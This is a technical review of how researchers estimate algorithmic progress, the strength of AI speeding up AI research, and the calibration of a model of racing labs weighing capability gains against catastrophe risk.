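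### Algorithmic progress as a residual

Researchers infer algorithmic progress from the capability gains that compute doesn't explain, much as economists infer productivity growth from the part of economic growth that capital and labour don't explain. Economists call that remainder the Solow residual, and it contains everything they failed to measure. The algorithmic residual likewise includes better data, better tuning and any compute that researchers didn't count.

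The most cited estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on how well each predicts text. They started from a scaling law, an equation in which prediction error $L$ falls as a model gets more parameters $N$ and more training data $D$, and let both inputs become more effective every year:

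$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-a' t} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-b' t}$$

Here $t$ is the publication date in years, and the other letters are fitted constants. The exponential terms represent algorithmic progress. The compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months, a fall of about 2.7x a year, which later authors usually round to 3x. The 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to a fall of 6.3x to 1.8x a year.

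That interval assumes the equation is correct. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared about 90 versions of it, and pooling the ten that predicted best widens the interval to 1.5–17.6 months. A halving every 1.5 months would mean a 256-fold efficiency gain each year. The estimate covers only pre-training, when a model learns to predict text, and leaves out later training that teaches it to follow instructions or reason at length.

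Ho, Denain and colleagues used their capability scale to include those later stages. They assumed that

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

where $F$ is training compute, $k$ is the value of more compute when methods stay the same, and $b$ is the quality of the methods. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of $e^{\Delta b/k}$.

The value of $k$ was estimated by comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family, because models in the same generation share a training recipe. The estimates averaged 0.168. With that value, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models, so the compute needed fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, each year.

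The result depends heavily on $k$. Using only the Llama 2 models gives 4x a year, and using only the Llama 3.1 models gives 20x. A smaller $k$ means compute accounts for less of the observed gain and algorithms for more, and each unit of gain is equivalent to more compute. Across all three families the range is 1x to 50x. Ho, Denain and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 figure less than the others but found no strong reason to exclude it.

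In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) applied a similar calculation to time horizons and estimated 3.5x a year. Their 95 percent interval converts to a range of 2x to 37x a year.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate. The post is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. It measures catch-up progress, the yearly reduction in the compute needed to match a capability that someone has already reached. It fits a trend line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each capability level with the least compute, and finds a reduction of 16x to 60x a year.

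| Estimate | Measured on | Fall in compute needed per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012 to 2023 | about 3x | 1.8x to 6.3x |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Frontier models on the joined benchmarks | about 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons | 3.5x | 2x to 37x |
| MIRI | Most compute-efficient models, 2023 to 2025 | 16x to 60x | |

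### Why the estimates differ

The choice of models explains part of the spread. When Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted a line through the models with the best methods at each date, instead of those with the highest capability, their central estimate rose from 6x to 9x. The most efficient models are often not the most capable ones. They excluded distilled models, which are small models trained on the outputs of a large one, because a distilled model's training compute doesn't include the compute used for the large one.

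The later data also include reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. They need less training compute to reach a given score but more compute for each answer. An estimate based only on training compute counts the reduction in training compute as progress but leaves out the extra compute per answer. Newer models may also score higher because developers tuned them to popular benchmarks, or because test questions leaked into their training data. Either would inflate MIRI's estimate more than it would inflate an estimate based on text prediction.

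The MIRI figure also omits models whose developers don't publish their compute, which gives a few models with published estimates, such as Grok 3, more influence over the trend line. But commenters on the post point to capability levels without those few models, where the compute needed still falls 16x to 26x a year. So the lower end of MIRI's range seems fairly robust to this problem, and the 60x estimate seems less so.

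The share of progress credited to algorithms also depends on the performance target. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress*, a study of image recognition, showed that algorithms look unimportant when the target is easy, because early methods can reach it with a little more compute. When the target is hard, algorithms seem to explain almost all of the progress, because early methods might need an enormous amount of compute to reach it.

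Estimates of algorithmic progress of 3x to 4x a year are common. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4x in 2025. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) concludes only that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more, and warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms. This matters for a race because a rival can buy data more easily than a research breakthrough.

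The right estimate depends on whether the actor is a leader or a follower. A frontier figure of 3x to 6x is the better starting point for a leader trying to reach something new. A catch-up figure suits a follower repeating what the leader did, but using it for the leader would greatly exaggerate how fast the frontier moves.

### Two explanations that fit the same record

Suppose that the logarithm of the time horizon grows each year by

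$$a g + b$$

where $g$ is the yearly growth in the logarithm of training compute, $a$ is the effect of compute, and $b$ is a trend that continues whatever happens to compute. Horizons growing 3.4x a year, close to the long-run doubling time of seven months, give a total of $\ln 3.4 = 1.22$. Compute growing 4.5x a year gives $g = \ln 4.5 = 1.50$. The record then requires

$$1.50\,a + b = 1.22$$

which is one equation with two unknowns. With $a = 0.81$ and $b = 0$, compute explains everything. With $a = 0.40$ and $b = 0.62$, it explains about half. Both reproduce the past exactly.

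They disagree as soon as compute slows. If $g$ halves to 0.75, compute grows about 2.1x a year:

| | Effect of compute ($a$) | Trend ($b$) | Horizon growth now | Horizon growth if $g$ halves | Time for a tenfold rise if $g$ halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute explains everything | 0.81 | 0 | 3.4x | 1.8x | 3.8 years |
| Compute explains about half | 0.40 | 0.62 | 3.4x | 2.5x | 2.5 years |

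Without the slowdown, a tenfold rise takes 1.9 years in both cases.

Statisticians call this problem collinearity. Two explanatory variables move together so closely that their effects can't be separated reliably. Compute and date aren't perfectly correlated, so a regression will still give an estimate of $a$, but an unreliable one. If their correlation is 0.99, the standard error of $a$ is about seven times what it would be if they were unrelated. Adding more models along the same trend reduces that error only slowly. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues list this among the limits of their own estimate, because developers introduced better algorithms and larger training runs at the same time.

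Variation in compute that is unrelated to date helps separate the effect of compute from that of algorithmic progress. Models of different sizes from one family provide this variation because they share methods and differ mainly in compute. Whitfill and colleagues compared models within the Llama 3.1 family and within Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, and estimated that one percent more training compute raises the horizon by about 0.45 percent.

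Putting $a = 0.45$ into the equation gives $b = 0.54$. This isn't enough to settle the matter in favour of the table's second row, because $b$ is supposed to be a trend that continues whatever happens to compute, and the comparison within families shows only that something other than training compute produced the rest of the growth. If that something was research, and research itself runs on compute, $b$ will fall when compute slows.

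### The case that horizons follow compute

Whitfill and colleagues make this argument formally. They start by assuming that the horizon depends on effective compute (training compute times algorithmic efficiency). Writing $g_C$ for the growth rate of training compute, $g_A$ for that of algorithmic efficiency, and $\gamma$ for the effect of one percent more effective compute, the horizon grows at the rate

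$$g_Y = \gamma\,(g_C + g_A).$$

They then borrow a standard equation from the economics of innovation. Algorithmic efficiency $A$ improves with the compute $E$ that a lab spends on experiments, but improvements may get harder to find as $A$ rises:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Dividing both sides by $A$ shows that the growth rate $g_A$ is proportional to $E^\lambda / A^\beta$. This ratio rises when $g_A$ is below $(\lambda/\beta)\,g_E$ and falls when $g_A$ is above it, so $g_A$ settles at that value. The rate of algorithmic progress is then a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute.

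If training and experiments also keep constant shares of a lab's research compute $R$, everything grows in step with that total:

$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_R$$

In this account, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of horizons. Algorithms still matter, but their contribution is part of the effect of compute, with no separate trend.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending forecast to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80 percent reliability it arrives seven years later than under the simple trend. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

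This result depends on several assumptions, the most important being that compute is the only research input that limits progress. The model therefore cannot represent a future in which AI researchers speed up algorithmic progress on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which human researchers contribute and OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6x a year. In that version, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50, so adding human labour changes little.

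Another assumption is that $\gamma$ stays constant as models grow. Across the Llama and Qwen models, a single slope explains 91 percent of the variation within families, or 95 percent after a correction for models trained on more or less data than is optimal for their size. But the gains seem to level off for the largest models. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. They describe the evidence as consistent with their theory but not decisive, partly because it comes from only two families.

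The argument also relies on horizons having grown at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that frontier capability grew by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 after, and they note a similar change in METR's data, where the doubling time fell from seven months to four. If compute explained everything, its growth would also have had to almost double on a log scale, from 4.5x to nearly 20x a year. Compute records show no such increase, although data after 2024 are sparse. The more likely cause is reasoning models, an advance in method that a strict proportionality between compute and horizons doesn't predict. The acceleration itself is uncertain, because the detection method also reported one 38 percent of the time in simulated data that had none.

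Race models face a further difficulty because Whitfill and colleagues fitted their ratio to OpenAI alone, and OpenAI's researchers also learn from other labs. If one lab's compute growth slows while other labs' compute keeps growing, that lab can still use methods that others publish or that new staff bring. The proportional rule is therefore more plausible for a slowdown that affects every lab than for one that affects a single competitor.

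### When better algorithms need more compute

All the estimates so far treat algorithmic efficiency as a multiplier, assuming that a new method that halves the compute needed for a small model also halves it for a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with and without historical improvements.

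Most of the tested changes brought modest gains. Together, the changes made a small model 7.9x as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modelling before 2017. Multiplying the individual gains would have predicted 21.7x, so the improvements partly overlap. By contrast, the advantage of switching from LSTMs to transformers, the design behind today's language models, grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9x as much compute as the transformer at one level of performance and 29x as much at a higher level.

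Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360x since 2012, or about 2.1x a year. The switch to transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data together account for 88 percent of this gain on a logarithmic scale. The total is well below the 22,000x that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' rate implies. For very small models, the gain over the same period could be as low as 20x.

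If efficiency gains depend on the amount of training compute, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. Suppose developers train a transformer that activates only part of its network for each word, and every year they train the same design with more compute. Its efficiency advantage grows 63 percent a year over an LSTM but stays at 2x over an ordinary transformer, so the measured rate of progress is either 63 percent or zero, although no one has invented anything new. A modeller who applies a growth rate measured against an old baseline to today's models may be projecting gains that come entirely from larger training runs.

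Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show what this does to the idea of effective compute. In the usual model, capability $C$ is the product of algorithmic quality $A$ and training compute $T$:

$$C = A \cdot T$$

In their alternative, algorithms help only as far as there is compute to exploit them:

$$C = \min(A, T)\cdot T$$

If $A = 300$ and $T = 100$, the alternative gives a capability of $100 \times 100 = 10{,}000$. Doubling $A$ to 600 leaves capability the same, while doubling $T$ to 200 raises it to 40,000. In the usual model, doubling either one would double capability.

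A modeller could easily mistake the second world for the first. If algorithms always stay ahead of compute, capability equals $T^2$. A modeller who assumes the usual model and calculates $A$ as $C/T$ will get $A = T$ and conclude that algorithms have improved exactly as fast as compute has grown, say 4.5x a year. If compute then stops growing, they will predict that capability keeps rising 4.5x a year, but it will stop rising.

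The difference also affects the size of a leader's advantage. Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute, a follower has 25, and both know the same algorithms. The usual model makes the leader four times as capable. In the alternative with $A = 100$, the leader reaches 10,000 and the follower 625, a ratio of 16. Sharing every research result would not close that gap, because the follower lacks the compute to use them. With $A = 25$, the ratio is four again.

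Cunningham and colleagues seem to overstate the case when they write that the experiments show "conclusively" that the simple product is wrong. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are long extrapolations, and Gundlach and colleagues caution that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. The experiments also leave out improvements in training data, which could help small models a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a small model by current standards, fell about 700-fold from 2019 to 2026, or about 2.5x a year.

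They also suggest why algorithmic progress might continue even if compute stopped growing. Researchers expected ever more compute, which may be why the methods they found work best at large scale. During a long shortage, labs would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university researchers already do. The historical record can't show how quickly this shift would produce results, because frontier training compute has grown throughout the period it covers.

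## Estimating how strongly AI speeds up AI research

AI systems now do part of the research that produces algorithmic progress. If better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI, a lab's lead could compound. A race model needs a number for the strength of this loop, but most of the historical record comes from a time when the loop barely existed.

### The research equation

The last section's account of compute and time horizons made algorithmic progress depend on experimental compute alone. The fuller version adds researchers. With $A$ for algorithmic efficiency, $E$ for the compute a lab spends on experiments and $L$ for research labour,

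$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\,A^{1-\beta}\,F(E,L)^{\lambda}$$

The function $F$ combines compute and labour into research effort, and $\theta$ sets the scale. The exponent $\lambda$ is usually 1 or less because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. As before, $\beta$ measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. The growth rate of efficiency, $g_A$, is proportional to $F^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$, so if $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are both 1, a lab that has doubled its efficiency needs twice the research effort to keep improving at the same rate.

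The ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$ is called the returns to research. When growth is steady, efficiency grows $r$ times as fast as research effort, so a modeller can estimate $r$ by dividing the historical growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort.

Now suppose that AI can do everything a human researcher does, and that better algorithms also make it cheaper to run. A lab with a fixed stock of chips can then run more AI researchers as $A$ rises. If labour is the only input that matters, research effort grows in proportion to $A$, which gives

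$$g_A \propto A^{\lambda - \beta}$$

Progress accelerates without any new chips or staff if $\lambda > \beta$, or equivalently $r > 1$. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.8$, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 15 percent. With $\beta = 1.25$, each doubling lowers it by 16 percent, so growth gradually slows toward zero.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses the same condition but assumes that returns worsen as software approaches its maximum efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the exponents to change over time. In their terms, a self-sustaining acceleration, in which growth speeds up while outside inputs stay fixed, can happen without an intelligence explosion, in which capability becomes infinite in finite time.

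Estimates of $r$ depend on what counts as research effort. Forethought, a research nonprofit, measured effort as the number of human researchers and found that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, which puts $r$ above 1. Cunningham and colleagues also count experimental compute and get about 1. If efficiency triples every year while the number of researchers doubles, counting only researchers gives $r = \ln 3/\ln 2 \approx 1.6$. If half of research spending goes to compute that grows 3.3x a year, total effort grows faster than the number of researchers, and $r$ falls to about 1.2.

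### Whether compute holds researchers back

A million AI researchers may achieve little if they have to queue for chips to run their experiments. How much they achieve depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily a lab can replace compute with labour. The usual form of $F$ is

$$F(E,L) = \left(\gamma E^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

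where $\gamma$ is the weight on compute. At $\sigma = 1$ it becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, $E^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$. The table shows what happens when a lab gets 100 times as much labour and no more compute, with $\gamma = 0.5$. The last column gives the condition for explosive growth that Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive for an AI that can fully replace human researchers.

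| $\sigma$ | Rise in research effort | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 2x | $\beta < 0$ |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 10x | $(1-\gamma)\lambda > \beta$ |
| 2 (substitutes) | 30x | $\lambda > \beta$ |

When $\sigma$ is below 1, fixed compute limits research effort no matter how many researchers there are. Growth can then explode only if $\beta$ is negative, meaning that each improvement makes the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough for explosive growth.

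To estimate $\sigma$, they collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 yearly observations in all. They assumed that each firm chooses the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wants to do. With $w$ for wages and $p$ for the price of compute, this implies

$$\ln\frac{E}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant}$$

If wages double relative to the price of compute and firms respond by quadrupling compute per employee, $\sigma$ is 2. Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes.

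The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, so the useful input is research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. This adds the term $(1-\sigma)\ln T$ to the equation, where $T$ is training compute. The estimate of $\sigma$ drops to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If $\sigma$ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

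The two versions give different results because they measure the price of compute differently. The price of a single operation fell steeply relative to wages, and labour's share of costs fell too, so firms were evidently replacing staff with compute as staff became relatively more expensive. But the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages, because training runs grew so quickly. On that measure, staff became relatively cheaper and their share of costs still fell, which is what happens when staff and compute are complements.

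We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it to one third of training compute for every firm and year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in this ratio would do no harm if the true ratio were constant, but assuming a constant ratio holds the number of frontier experiments constant by construction and puts training compute on both sides of the second equation. That equation's very close fit ($R^2 = 0.98$) is therefore weak evidence for it, and Whitfill and Wu warn that its estimate could be badly wrong.

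The first estimate is also less stable than they suggest. It stays above 2 when they use only data from DeepMind, which has the best wage data, but falls to 1.49 when they start the sample in 2020 and to 0.89 when they change how they calculate compute prices. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, although 0.89 implies complements and the other estimates imply substitutes.

A race modeller who needs $\sigma$ should try values above and below 1. If $\sigma$ is below 1, no number of AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, and the lab with the most experimental compute keeps its advantage. If it is above 1, a lab that automates research first could widen its lead over a rival with the same compute.

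### How simulations close the loop

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, models the feedback loop within a single leading lab. It uses METR's time horizons to estimate what AI can do with a given amount of effective compute. As effective compute rises, the share of coding tasks that AI takes over rises along an S-shaped curve. Coding labour and experimental compute together determine how many experiments the lab can run. The model multiplies that number by "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them, to get research effort. Research effort then raises software efficiency through the research equation, which raises effective compute and starts the loop again.

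In the model, compute and coding labour are mild complements, with a central $\sigma$ of about 0.87. Once AI has automated coding, further acceleration depends mostly on research taste. If only research taste improves, each doubling of research speed takes 20 percent longer than the one before under the median parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters. In 38 percent of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

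METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduces the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to eight. If AI can do a fraction $f$ of research tasks, people concentrate on the rest, and their labour goes $1/(1-f)$ times as far. Efficiency then follows

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha}E^{\zeta}A^{1-\beta}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ are the returns to labour and compute. The fraction $f$ rises with effective compute at a speed $v$ but never quite reaches 1. Thomas Kwa, who wrote the note, calls the parameter values "basically educated guesses".

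Those guesses alone rule out a self-sustaining acceleration. When $f$ is close to 1 and compute is fixed, $1/(1-f)$ grows roughly as $A^{v}$, so progress accelerates only if $\alpha v > \beta$. In Kwa's ranges, $\alpha$ is at most 0.35 and $v$ is at most 0.67, so $\alpha v$ is at most about 0.23, while $\beta$ is at least 0.3. The median run still reaches 99 percent automation in 2032, largely because Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6x a year and staff doubles every year until 2029. He left out superhuman research taste and full automation to be conservative.

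In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the whole economy, AI speeds up AI research by increasing the money available for it. A planner divides investment among chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital. More effective compute automates more tasks, automation raises economic output, and the planner invests part of the extra output in AI. Software efficiency follows a version of the research equation in which the input is research spending in dollars, so the model has no separate variables for human and AI researchers. Software growth also slows as efficiency approaches an assumed maximum. When efficiency is halfway to that maximum on a logarithmic scale, the same research effort produces half the growth it would without a limit.

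In GATE, the automated share of tasks stays at its starting level until training compute, adjusted for the extra compute that models use when they run, reaches a threshold. The share then rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute until AI can do every task. If full automation takes 100,000 times as much compute as the threshold, each tenfold increase automates a fifth of the tasks that remained at the start. Epoch AI sets the starting share so that compute spending in GATE matches the share of world output that now goes to compute. This fit does not determine how much compute full automation would take, which users choose themselves.

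| Model | Set from data | Set from judgement |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model | Measured time horizons, recent compute and staff, today's coding speed-up (a rough estimate) | Horizon needed to automate coding, whether horizon doublings get easier, effect of unlimited coding labour, value of research taste |
| METR's simpler model | Near-term compute growth | Share of research automated in January 2026, speed of further automation, returns to labour and compute, how fast ideas get harder to find |
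| GATE | Chip prices and depreciation, trade-off between training and running models, starting share of automated tasks | Compute needed for full automation, where automation begins to pick up, maximum software efficiency |

The judgements in the AI Futures Model span a very wide range. Its 90 percent interval for the research speedup from unlimited coding labour is 2x to 201x. Kwa found that another parameter, which determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049.

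GATE and the AI Futures Model also include no competing labs that respond to each other. A race modeller can borrow their equations but has to add rival labs, each with its own staff, compute and access to AI.

### A rough test of whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues avoid specifying how humans, AI and compute combine. In their model, algorithmic efficiency raises capability, capability raises research effort, and research effort improves algorithms. The loop sustains an acceleration if the product of its links is above 1:

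$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\cdot \varepsilon_{R,C}\cdot \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first factor is the returns to research, where $g_R$ is the growth rate of research effort. The other two are the elasticity of research effort with respect to capability, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, and the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$.

For the first factor, they assume that algorithmic progress and research effort both grow 3x a year, which makes the ratio 1. They base the figure for research effort on growth of 2x to 3x a year in staff at frontier labs and about 3.3x in the stock of chips. For the third factor, they use their estimate of 6.5 ECI points per factor of $e$ in training compute, which assumes that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute at every scale. The loop then sustains itself if $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ exceeds $1/6.5$, or about 0.15,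 which means that one more ECI point has to raise research productivity by about 15 percent.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives $\ln 4/16$, or about 9 percent a point. Their starting point, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was released in February 2025, when coding tools had no clear benefit. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, so they conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

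This conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues' table of evidence includes an estimate of 10x a year. If research effort still grows 3x, the returns to research rise to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent a point, below the 9 percent they calculate. A twofold gain in productivity would give only 4 percent, which is below the threshold in either case.

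The 9 percent is also an average. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The average would be the same, but each of the last four points would have added about 17 percent, which is above their threshold.

Their second method of estimating $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ suggests the opposite. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers by a parameter for the value of better models relative to more copies. Older studies estimate that parameter at 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, labs would have to spend about half their research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 even the whole budget would fall just short. No public data shows the actual share. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months, but did not give the starting share.

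| Quantity | Evidence that Cunningham and colleagues found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | 3x to 10x a year | Uncertain training compute since 2024 |
| Growth of research staff | 2x to 3x a year | Headcounts include other staff |
| Growth of experimental compute | About 3.3x a year, from chip totals | Unknown share of research spending |
| Compute for running AI researchers | None | Labs publish no totals |
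| Substitution between labour and compute | Whitfill and Wu's estimates | Inconclusive |
| Effect of AI on research productivity | 1.4x to 2x in one survey, 4x in another | Self-reports, and no measure of what one more unit of capability adds |
| Effect of algorithms on capability | 6.5 ECI points per factor of $e$ | Assumes progress is the same at every scale |

Even a loop that passes the test might produce only a temporary spurt. If AI improves some algorithms much faster than others, those that lag become the bottleneck. Some gains are also limited, since code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues cite, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars had been spent per run, while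 returns to human labour fell much more slowly.

### What the labs measure

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. The companies' figures cover different stages of the feedback loop, and few of them measure the quantity a race model needs.

Code output is the easiest to count. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint as Claude produces more code. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. To convert code into research output, METR (2026), in an analysis of Anthropic's productivity, considers a Cobb-Douglas function:

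$$Y = q_c^{\,s}\,q_o^{\,1-s}$$

Here $q_c$ is code output, $q_o$ is all other output, and $s$ is the share of staff time spent on coding. If code output rises eightfold and nothing else changes, research output rises 1.9x when $s$ is 0.3 and 2.8x when it is 0.5. The rise is smaller if the extra code is less valuable than the code people wrote before.

Staff surveys are a direct way to estimate productivity, but people judge their own productivity poorly. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions, and noted that its own research had found calibrated answers hard to get. It also objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility of a large acceleration before AI fully automates research.

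In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. This share, which Anthropic rated using its own models, measures how much of the work Claude directs under human supervision, not how much faster the work gets done. Even if that 26 percent had taken up 26 percent of staff time and now took none, staff would get through the work only $1/(1-0.26)$, or 1.35, times as fast.

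Anthropic has also found no sustained twofold acceleration. This finding is closer to what a race model needs because it concerns the pace of progress rather than the amount of work AI does. But a loop can be strong enough to sustain itself before it doubles the pace. In the earlier example with $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.8$, efficiency has to rise 32-fold before its growth rate doubles, which takes about 2.3 years starting from 3x a year. A lab could also double its pace without the loop, by buying far more chips.

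### Why the older record says little

Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did no research work before 2025, and call this very defensible up to 2023. The assumption makes their calculation possible, but it leaves no variation in AI labour in their data. A regression on those years can therefore show how labs combined human labour with compute, but not how research responds when AI does most of the thinking. Kwa likewise explains that he did not test his model on earlier data because the automation he wants to model had hardly begun.

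Automation would also push labs outside the range of the historical data. Research compute per employee rose for most of the past decade, so the data show what happens when each researcher gets more compute. Rapid automation would reduce compute per researcher. In Kwa's faster simulations, the number of human and AI coders grows so quickly that each has much less compute in 2030 than today. Two values of $\sigma$ that fit the past about equally well can give very different predictions under those conditions, as the table of 100-fold increases in labour showed.

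Better evidence would come from changing one input at a time. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs randomly vary how much labour and experimental compute each team gets, possibly using AI labour instead of people to save money. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If doubling either alone would add little but doubling both would add a lot, the inputs are complements.

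The most useful experiment for estimating $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ would randomly assign researchers to an older or a newer model. Most existing studies compare AI with no AI, so they don't measure what one more unit of capability adds. Labs would need to repeat the experiment with each generation, because the effect has probably been growing. They could also publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers, which would fill the row with the fewest entries in Cunningham and colleagues' table without revealing any research methods.

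## Setting the incentives to race and the risk of catastrophe

Staff surveys and code counts give a rough idea of how much AI speeds up AI research. There is no comparable evidence for what a lab would gain by finishing first or how likely a catastrophe is along the way, the two quantities that determine how fast rivals choose to go. Gan's model of three racing labs is a useful example because Gan gives enough detail for a reader to redo much of the calibration by hand.

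### Compute, capability and danger

The model covers a takeoff period in which capability $F$ rises from 0, where AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every domain. Each lab has a stock of installed compute $K$ and divides it among capability research (a share $x$), safety research (a share $s$) and customers. With time $t$ in months,

$$K(t) = K_0e^{g_K t}, \qquad \frac{dF}{dt} = \theta e^{\rho F}(xK)^{\varepsilon}$$

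Here $g_K$ is the growth rate of compute, $\theta$ sets the overall speed and $\varepsilon$ is the research elasticity. The term $e^{\rho F}$ represents AI speeding up AI research. Gan sets $\rho$ to $\ln 10$, so the same compute produces progress ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff as at the start.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge $S$:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \sigma\left[\psi + (1-\psi)\left(\frac{s}{s_0}\right)^{\alpha}\right]$$

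The safety yield $\sigma$ is the knowledge a lab gains each month at its usual safety share $s_0$. Gan sets both $\psi$ and $\alpha$ to one half, so half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, and quadrupling the safety share makes learning only 1.5 times as fast.

The hazard, $\lambda$, depends on capability, speed and safety knowledge:

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\frac{dF}{dt}\right]e^{-S}$$

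The function $h(F)$ is the danger per month from using a model of capability $F$. The function $k(F)$ is the danger per unit of capability gained, which comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge reduces both by the same proportion. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research at the usual share cuts every later hazard to 36 percent of what it would have been.

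Adding up the hazard over the takeoff gives the cumulative hazard $H$, and the probability of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$. A probability of 75 percent corresponds to $H = \ln 4$, or about 1.386.

A lab that slows down reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, which lowers risk, but it also spends longer at each level exposed to $h(F)$, which raises risk. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only add exposure and make catastrophe more likely in this model, so even perfectly cooperative labs would not slow down. The case for slowing down therefore depends on $\sigma$, which nobody has measured.

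### When a racing lab stops speeding up

Each of the $N$ labs chooses one research share and keeps it for the whole takeoff. If lab $n$ arrives at date $T(x_n)$, its payoff is

$$U_n = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_m H(x_m)\right)e^{-rT(x_n)}\,(\Pi p_n + B)$$

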